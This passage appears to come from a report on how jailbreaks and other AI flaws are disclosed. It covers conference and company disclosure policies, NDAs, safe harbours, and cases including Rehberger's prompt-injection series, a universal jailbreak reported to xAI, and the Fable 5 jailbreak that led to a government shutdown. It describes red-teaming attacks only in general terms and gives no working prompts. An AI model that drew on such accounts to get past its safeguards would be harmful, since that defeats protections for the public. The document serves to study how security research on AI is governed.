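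This rule requires less than full coordination. Authors must notify the vendor but need not wait for a fix, so they can comply even if their jailbreak has none. The conference also lets authors post preprints during review. The deadline alone would allow an author to publish a preprint before notifying the vendor, although the organisers' general expectation that researchers avoid needless harm to users would weigh against doing so.

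The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, has changed its rules almost every year. For 2025, it introduced ethics guidelines and a policy on sharing code and data. For 2026, it required authors to discuss ethics and attest that their team's plans after publication were ethical. The final version of a paper had to analyse how the work affected each group with a stake in it, or justify using another method. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The organisers expect established methods to need little ethical analysis and want to reserve serious effort for new or substantial risks.

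Sharing code has remained compulsory in principle. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper could be rejected even after acceptance if its authors did not share their materials. The 2027 rules let authors withhold material for reasons that include "adversarial risk", but authors must say so in an appendix and, if possible, still show the material to reviewers. ACM CCS, the Association for Computing Machinery's security conference, has similar rules for 2026. A paper that analyses real-world vulnerabilities must include a section on ethics, and its authors may withhold material if releasing it early would make an attack easier.

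These rules therefore push authors towards telling vendors and publishing code at the same time. USENIX helps somewhat with the timing, since an author whose paper is due in January 2027 can ask for an embargo until the symposium opens on 11 August, nearly seven months later. That easily covers the usual 90-day deadline, but it doesn't help with a flaw that nobody can repair, and a researcher without a permanent job may not want to wait that long to publish.

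Authors at language-processing conferences have had less specific guidance. Lent and colleagues point to the Association for Computing Machinery's general code of ethics, which can't settle every dilemma, and say that strict ethics requirements are not the norm in their field. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist that covers ethics and social impact in broad terms. One test of whether rules matter would be to compare how often authors at the two kinds of conference report disclosure for attacks on the same commercial models. Lent and colleagues sampled only one kind, so their results don't allow this comparison.

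### What company policies accept

A researcher who decides to report a flaw to a vendor has to find out whether the vendor accepts reports. Piao and colleagues selected 264 companies from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36 per cent. Forty per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and the rest offered little more than an email address.

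Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw. The resulting percentages have very small denominators:

| Kind of flaw | Mentions accepting it | All mentions | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 10 | 90% |
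| Corrupting training data | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The 27 per cent figure for jailbreaks thus represents three of the 11 companies that mentioned them, or about 1 per cent of all 264 companies. Some of the other 253 might still accept a jailbreak report. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, which had fixed prompt injections although its policy did not mention AI.

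The order of the table fits the outcome-oriented view that a flaw counts if it breaks a recognised security property. Companies readily accept reports of leaked customer data, and nearly all that mention model copying want it reported, since the model is their own property. They are least willing to accept reports of flaws whose harm lies in the model's output. Harmful and false content made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports about it. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the incidents come largely from news coverage, which favours visible harms over less noticeable break-ins.

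Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 companies "proactive" for clarifying how to report at least some AI flaws. Only nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight, including OpenAI, send people to a separate form or address and don't pay for reports made there. The 115 "silent" companies have a reporting channel but don't mention AI. Of these, 49 use an outside platform, and the platforms have added AI categories to their submission forms, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company will consider the report.

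The name of the last profile, "restrictive", is slightly misleading, because only seven of its 103 companies refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no reporting channel for anything, and many may be young firms that haven't created one yet. Finders face the same obstacle either way, but a firm that has merely neglected to set up a channel could solve the problem by providing an email address.

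Of the nine companies that actively encourage AI reports, five publish guides to testing and four offer educational material, in one case a series of videos for complete beginners. The travel site Skyscanner supplies a sample query for testing its assistant for bias. These companies evidently expect some testers to be new to the work. Only two of the 29 companies that merely list AI flaws provide a guide of this kind.

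Of the policies that mention AI, 38 per cent restrict who may take part, often by excluding people from certain countries or people subject to export controls. Among policies that don't mention AI, 28 per cent have such restrictions. Since institutions in Asia produce much of the published research, these restrictions could have a large effect on participation, but Piao and colleagues don't say which countries are excluded or how many people are affected.

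The policies are changing quickly. The earliest AI clause that Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023 and at least 20 did in 2024. The study ends in August 2025, and Piao and colleagues could not see invitation-only programmes, so it probably understates what companies accept today.

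### The terms at five leading developers

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the largest developers' terms for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release. Both have first-hand knowledge of the process, but they would also benefit from the looser contracts and wider rewards they recommend, so their quotations from company terms are better evidence than their account of the companies' motives.

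| Developer | Jailbreak reports accepted | Non-disclosure agreement | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, open to accepted applicants | Yes, covering prompts, outputs, findings and communications | Only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic, weapons programme | The same four kinds of weapon, open to accepted applicants | Yes, covering even jailbreaks that the company has resolved | Only with the company's consent |
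| Anthropic, cyber programme | Jailbreaks of the model Fable 5 for hacking, open to anyone, unpaid | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing with the company |
| Google | Excluded from disclosure programmes, with feedback buttons inside the product instead | No jailbreak programme to attach one to | No agreed terms |
| Meta | Excluded from disclosure programmes | No jailbreak programme to attach one to | No agreed terms |
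| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from its bounty, with an email address for safety concerns | No jailbreak programme to attach one to | No agreed terms |

Google and Meta appear here as refusing jailbreak reports, while Piao and colleagues count both among the companies that most actively encourage AI reports. These accounts are compatible because both companies refuse reports of forbidden output but welcome reports of many other flaws in their AI products, such as those that expose a user's data.

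Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons. A user can mark a response as unsafe or fill in a form to report it as unlawful in their country. Neither option has a place to describe the method that produced the response, and neither guarantees a reply. This is a serious drawback when reporting a universal jailbreak, because the technique would work on many other requests and so matters much more than the single bad answer.

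Barton-Cooper and Gleave find no time limit on confidentiality in the contracts for the weapons programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also think it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The contracts therefore hinder coordination when it is most useful, which is when a flaw transfers between models.

Anthropic's cyber programme has few of these restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended over its hacking abilities. The timing supports their explanation, but Anthropic could reasonably treat hacking and biological weapons differently even without government pressure. Coordinated disclosure is already normal among people who work on hacking, and defenders can often use what they publish, whereas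 instructions for a biological weapon give the public no comparable way to protect itself.

### Why companies restrict reports

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies give for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies said such reports fail to demonstrate a real impact, and seven said the "attack" is only the model's expected behaviour. Five cited results that nobody can reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw.

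Google argues against accepting jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and because preventing jailbreaks altogether may be infeasible. The first reason holds if the concern is one customer harming another, as in ordinary computer security, but not if the concern is weapons, where the user is the attacker and the victims are elsewhere. The second reason is stronger. OpenAI similarly holds that problems with a model are poorly suited to bug bounties because they aren't separate faults that someone can fix directly. If so, a programme that paid for every jailbreak could spend a great deal and leave the model about as easy to break as before.

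Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this, and much of their case depends on being right about it. They say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Blocking a class mitigates the problem without fixing it, but may be enough to justify reporting. Each report is valuable, and a short embargo makes sense, if a few examples are enough to block a class. But if every blocked jailbreak has a close variant that still works, the company gains little from the report and publication remains dangerous after the embargo ends.

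Secrecy about resolved jailbreaks is the hardest restriction to defend. While a jailbreak still works, an NDA stops anyone from publishing instructions that others could use, a risk Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept is serious. Once the company has blocked the jailbreak, that argument is much weaker. Readers might still adapt the published method or use it on a competitor's unrepaired model, but those risks are reasons to leave out details and warn the competitor. They don't justify requiring a researcher to get permission to say that she once found a jailbreak and that the company took four months to respond.

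Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect two less respectable motives, embarrassment and fear of liability. Developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, so a successful jailbreak embarrasses them. They also decide how severe each report is, often by criteria they don't publish. As for liability, legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. These incentives are real, but they don't show why any particular company wrote its rules as it did. Some companies may lack the staff to judge so many reports.

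### Legal protection for outside testers

A company's scope rules also affect whether researchers can safely test its products. Trying to get forbidden output from a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy. A safe harbour can excuse this, but typically only for testing within the stated rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that when a company excludes jailbreaks from its programme, researchers can't be sure that the safe harbour covers them. They may have no way to report a flaw and no protection for having found it.

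Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18 per cent of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, have such a clause. Among policies that don't mention AI, 36 per cent require researchers to comply with the law, but three-quarters of these name no statute or regulation, so an independent tester has to guess what they forbid.

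In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. Lent and colleagues note that this guidance is not part of the statute, so some of the research may still be unlawful even though the department doesn't intend to prosecute it. The guidance also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

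In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, who later co-created FLARE-AI, and many co-authors asked AI developers to give researchers a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension. The technical safe harbour matters because a researcher who loses her account loses access to the system she studies, even if nobody sues her. To keep attackers from claiming the same protection, the proposal would let trusted outside bodies help decide which accounts qualify. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

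Some advocates also sought a change through copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In 2024 the office recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other harmful output in generative AI. It acknowledged that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the ban on bypassing locks. That conclusion supports the view that reform should target terms of service and account bans, which Congress or the companies themselves could change.

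*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), again with Longpre as lead author, called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system to pass each report to everyone it affects. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that companies can adopt as a standard text. This saves companies from drafting their own and gives researchers one set of promises to learn, but it protects researchers only at companies that adopt it.

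### Proposals for a shared channel

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice through its link to CERT/CC. Neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC can compel a developer to respond or release a researcher from an existing NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome FLARE-AI as an early step and note that it depends on developers choosing to engage.

They would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, judge their severity by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to respond. The finder could then publish with credit and receive a reward that the developers jointly fund. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long its developer took to deal with them, which outsiders cannot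 now find out.

In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower contracts. An NDA could cover the full prompts and the harmful output but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. It could also let them inform governments and other affected developers. These changes would keep nearly all the secrecy that protects the public, so a company that refused them would need to explain its other reasons for secrecy.

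The clearinghouse would involve harder choices. It would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which attackers would want to steal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that it verify every submitter's identity. This might reassure developers, but many hobbyists work under pseudonyms and might prefer to keep posting on social media. A common severity standard may also be hard to agree on, although Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has published one for hacking jailbreaks.

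### Whether the rules deter anyone

A restrictive clause in a company's policy shows what the company could do to a researcher, but not how many researchers read it and gave up. Policies also don't record who declined to sign an NDA or never learned that a programme existed. Papers have the same limitation, because they cover only finished, published work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer some hints that NDAs may discourage participation. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with its product. In an online discussion of an OpenAI bounty for biological risks, one anonymous user wrote that the topic suited their interests but that the NDA was "a lot to ask". It isn't clear whether they would have applied without the NDA.

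Anthropic's two programmes could provide a better test, since the same company now runs one with an NDA and one without. If it published how many people applied to or used each, and how many were academics or independent researchers, outsiders could begin to see how much the NDA reduces participation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the weapons programme pays and the cyber programme does not, and because far more people know how to look for software flaws than know enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer.

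## Evidence from particular disclosures, 2019 to 2026

Individual cases show how a vendor behaves when a report arrives and what happens afterwards to the person who sent it, which published rules don't record. Often, though, only one side has given an account.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company said people could use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI was both finder and vendor, and it was worried by how well the model worked. Since there was nothing to patch, it released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, looking for signs of misuse between releases. It also let some outside researchers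 study the larger versions early.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of shutting out academics who wanted to check its claims. Supporters replied that AI researchers needed practice withholding models before someone built a dangerous one. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That fits the critics' view, but OpenAI would have found much the same if the delay had prevented misuse.

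Other people could build the model too. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released their own copy of the full-sized model, well before OpenAI released the original. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy in June and planned to publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that he didn't think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous, but he didn't want to undermine a habit of caution that later models might require. (His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

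Holding back did not harm Leahy's career. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and released them for anyone to download. By contrast, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an online service. This probably mattered more to outside security researchers than the nine-month delay in GPT-2's full release, because they now needed an account to test the model, and OpenAI could close that account.

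### One flaw and many vendors

*Bad Characters* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot, described adversarial inputs that look normal to a person but make language systems fail. The inputs worked on commercial services from Microsoft and Google and on downloadable models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, so no vendor could repair the flaw for the others. The researchers told several of the vendors, whose response was weak.

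Boucher and Anderson also found a related flaw, which they called Trojan Source, in the tools that programmers use to read and run code. They reported it to 19 suppliers, coordinated with them for 99 days, and published on 1 November 2021. All 19 suppliers acknowledged the report and nine committed to a patch. Eleven had programmes that offered payment, and five of those paid, at an average of $2,246. *Talking Trojan* (2022) compares the two disclosures and finds that the makers of language systems responded more weakly.

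The comparison is useful because the same people found the flaws and the flaws were related. It is imperfect because a flaw in programmers' tools threatens a supplier's customers more clearly than a bad translation does. Still, software suppliers had staff whose job was to receive reports and issue patches. People who maintain a translation system expect it to make some mistakes, and they may well have treated the reported flaw as another one.

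The weak response seems to have done the researchers little harm. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted *Bad Characters* for its 2022 meeting, and Boucher later published related attacks on search engines. A bounty hunter who reported the same finding and got the same response would have had less reason to continue.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, a corporate red-teamer who once led such work at Microsoft, writes a blog about attacks on AI products. In August 2025 he published a series of flaws there under the title "Month of AI Bugs". The format came from software security, where HD Moore had published a browser bug every day in July 2006 to show how common such bugs were. Most of Rehberger's flaws were in AI agents that write and run code, and most involved prompt injection.

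Rehberger had first reported the flaws privately, and by August the vendors' responses varied widely. At least four had shipped fixes for flaws in the series, including Anthropic for its coding agent Claude Code, Microsoft for GitHub Copilot and Amazon for its coding assistant. Cognition had not shipped a fix for its agent Devin more than 120 days after his report. The makers of Windsurf, a coding tool that Cognition had just agreed to buy, acknowledged his report in the spring and then, he said, stopped answering his questions.

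Rehberger therefore practised coordinated disclosure with the vendors who responded, and something closer to full disclosure with those who didn't. He could reasonably say that the second group had had enough time, since 120 days is longer than the usual 90-day deadline. But users of an unrepaired agent learned of the flaw on the same day as attackers. They could protect themselves mainly by no longer giving the agent access to sensitive files, which only helped those who read the blog or heard about it.

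The series raised Rehberger's profile, and in December he presented the work at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual hackers' conference in Germany. But he already had a job and a following, so publicly criticizing large companies for a month was less risky for him than for someone looking for work at one of them.

### A report to xAI

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, through the company's email address for safety concerns. In his August 2026 article with Gleave, he says he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

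This is only Barton-Cooper's account, and a company can act on a report without telling the person who sent it. But the sender can't tell a quiet repair from an unread email. Barton-Cooper had no fix to wait for and no deadline agreed with the company. He still waited ten months to tell the story and never published the method, though he could have posted the jailbreak on social media.

Better connections help only somewhat. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, works with several developers, but the article describes its experience as uneven. Developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. The two men have often had to contact someone they knew inside a company to get attention for a jailbreak, and a student who finds one usually doesn't know anyone to contact.

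Barton-Cooper stayed in the field and is now a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The article has made his complaint part of the public debate over how developers should receive such reports.

### The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to models that are good at hacking. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it warned at launch that some jailbreaks would still work.

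Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found one. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

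Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials that Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. In either account, Anthropic had at most about two days to deal with the finding before the government heard of it. Telling officials, though different from publishing, had a faster and larger effect here than most publications do.

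Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The Decoder reported that the 90 minutes followed the formal order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. In all the accounts, the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

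The Commerce Department, which controls exports, ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone's access. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

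The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had lost some officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for export controls before Fable's release. The case therefore doesn't show that a single jailbreak report is normally enough to get a model withdrawn.

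### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the order. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak led Fable to a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. IT-Online reprinted the statement in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026).

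In its fuller account of 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

If these test results are correct, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. They don't show whether the same jailbreak could have helped Fable find vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, which mattered more to anyone worried about Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. Anthropic was in a good position to know, but it also had a strong commercial interest in getting its model back on sale.

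Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This complaint is partly about how Anthropic responded to the report, and reasonable people could share it even if they thought the jailbreak was minor.

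Katie Moussouris, the founder of Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals then signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. The signatories argued that Fable and Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. The letter is strong evidence of what defenders wanted, but not an independent test of Amazon's findings.

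Moussouris also wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic, rather than Amazon, made the method public, which reversed the usual roles in coordinated disclosure. Anthropic outlined the method in its statement on the day of the order, and Moussouris gave more detail within three days, both to show how ordinary it was.

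### What it cost the people involved

Amazon's researchers got little visible credit. Anthropic's account mentions them only as Amazon researchers, and an engineer at the company told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked Amazon had "snitched". Amazon stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the government, but the two companies soon worked together again to review the report and develop a common way to rate jailbreaks.

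Moussouris had a harder time, although she had only been asked for an opinion. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have inflamed the dispute, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Kahn adds that Chris Krebs's support for her analysis didn't help. President Trump had dismissed Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency after the 2020 election. Whether or not this influenced the order, other experts could conclude that reviewing a disputed report for a developer might make them political targets.

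### How Fable came back

By 16 June, talks between Anthropic and the government had reached an impasse. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access the next day.

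The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share misuse reports with them before publishing. Researchers who report a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore expect the company to tell the government.

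The department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Fable's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The finding is awkward for the government, which had just withdrawn the model over the first set, though strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability.

### A new channel and a severity scale

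Anthropic then opened its no-NDA cyber programme on HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that participants may also report a flaw to other vendors whose models share it. Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A researcher in Barton-Cooper's position would at least know where to report a jailbreak if it concerned hacking and affected Fable.

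Anthropic's description of Fable's safeguards puts penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work in a high-risk group that the classifiers should block until the company can better identify trustworthy users. The classifiers should allow security education, although they sometimes block harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic therefore invites outsiders to test Fable's defences but prevents them from using Fable for much of their other work. Established organisations with access to Mythos face fewer limits.

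The company also published a draft of the scale for rating hacking jailbreaks that it is developing with its partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add up the scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has;
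- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort and skill he needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily he can obtain the technique.

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

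On Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would probably also be rated CJS-0. An official who believed that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities would score it high on the first point. The scale would help Anthropic and the official see exactly where they disagreed, but someone both trusted would still have to run the comparison. Developers also have an incentive to score low. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting assessors raise the calculated level, for instance when no remedy is likely soon, but never lower it. This doesn't help if the original scores are too low.

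On the fourth point, a technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score if it is already public. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its rating. This is a sensible way to measure the current danger to the public, but a report kept confidential may drop down the queue, while a jailbreak posted on social media gets immediate attention. Anthropic could avoid rewarding public posting by setting its deadlines according to how bad the jailbreak would be if it leaked.

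### Whether reports should go through government

While Fable was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to avoid a repeat. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) assumes that people will keep finding jailbreaks. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Fable, the institute had one working in single exchanges within hours and in longer tasks within days. (Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for hacking with Fable, so the institute's result was presumably narrower.) If jailbreaks are this common, a government that treats each one as an emergency will often be wrong.

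CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. The two agencies would reproduce each attack, try variants, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity, share the information within government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The government could then choose a response to match the risk, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

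CNAS's criteria for severity overlap with Anthropic's, but not completely:

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it give an attacker anything new and dangerous? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, across all subjects |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
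| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
| Does it last through long conversations and independent work by the model? | No separate criterion | Depth |

The proposal would have been useful in June because it would have let officials test Amazon's jailbreak on GPT-5.5 and other models before they decided anything. A neutral test would have been more convincing than Anthropic's tests or the reputation of the company that complained. CNAS acknowledges that the process would inform the government's decisions but not make them. An administration determined to act against a company could still do so.

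The main objection to sending reports through government is that the officials who receive them may also be in conflict with the vendor, as they were with Anthropic over military use of its models. They may also judge a technical review by the reviewer's politics, and they can do more damage than a vendor that ignores a report. A researcher might hesitate to report a minor flaw if hospitals and banks could lose a tool they use for defence as a result, though a competitor of the vendor might be less reluctant.

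Giving the government power over publication would also mean that researchers again need permission to discuss their own findings, much as they do under the NDAs at some company programmes, but from agencies with other interests. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may have its own use for an unrepaired flaw. CNAS could meet much of this objection by setting a time limit on any delay, after which finders could publish. Another option is an independent clearinghouse that had to notify the government, which would give officials the information without letting them control publication.

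The legal basis for a shutdown is also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. The government lifted the controls before any court decided the question. A source quoted by Axios thought companies would now avoid crossing the White House anyway, and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

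### How the norms moved

The dispute over GPT-2 was about whether a developer should release its own work, so it involved no outside finder and no one to receive a report. In 2021 Boucher and Anderson treated a flaw in a language system as they would a flaw in software, but many of the vendors didn't. Four years later, some of the companies in Rehberger's series handled prompt injection in a coding agent much as they would any other bug, with a private report followed by a fix and a public account.

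Disclosure norms for jailbreaks have developed more slowly, and the response to a report depends heavily on its subject. The person who told xAI that its model had answered questions about a chemical weapon heard nothing, while someone who now jailbreaks Fable for hacking has an open channel for reporting it and a promise of publication. A threat to the product seems to have done more in three weeks to bring about such rules than years of requests from researchers.

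The episode also added the government to the parties a finder might tell. A finder with access to senior officials can threaten to go to them, which is a much stronger threat than publication, and doesn't need to publish. Few people can call the Treasury secretary, so this option increases the influence of large companies over disclosure far more than that of independent researchers.

### Famous cases are a biased sample

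People hear about a disclosure when something goes wrong or when the finder writes about it, and angry finders are more likely to write. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that vendors receive 1,000 reports, handle 900 well and ignore 100. If 1% of the satisfied finders and 25% of the ignored ones publish their stories, readers will see 9 good experiences and 25 bad ones. About three-quarters of the public stories would then be complaints, although vendors ignored only a tenth of the reports. NDAs may also bias the public record the other way by preventing finders from complaining.

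These cases are even less typical of the people who do the work. Boucher had university colleagues and a publication record, Rehberger had a long career, and the Amazon researchers worked for one of the world's largest companies. Even the students who copied GPT-2 had access to expensive computing. All the named finders whose later careers are described here kept working in the field, which is partly why their stories are easy to find. People who send one report, hear nothing and take up another subject are unlikely to write about it, so researchers would have to ask them.

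## Evidence from interviews and surveys of practitioners

### People who attacked models for fun

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Formal red teams for language models barely existed then, so most of the participants had found the work on their own.

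Inie and her co-authors began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each of them to suggest others. They stopped at 28 people because new interviews were adding little. The participants included professors, machine-learning engineers, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), an artist, a game designer, an inventory worker at a cannabis farm and an unemployed person. Eight had doctorates, two had finished only high school, and one had dropped out of community college.

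Attacks on earlier models, such as image classifiers, had required a lot of technical skill. Anyone could attack a chatbot by typing ordinary sentences, and could tell from the reply whether the attack had worked. One participant turned these attacks into a game for friends and family.

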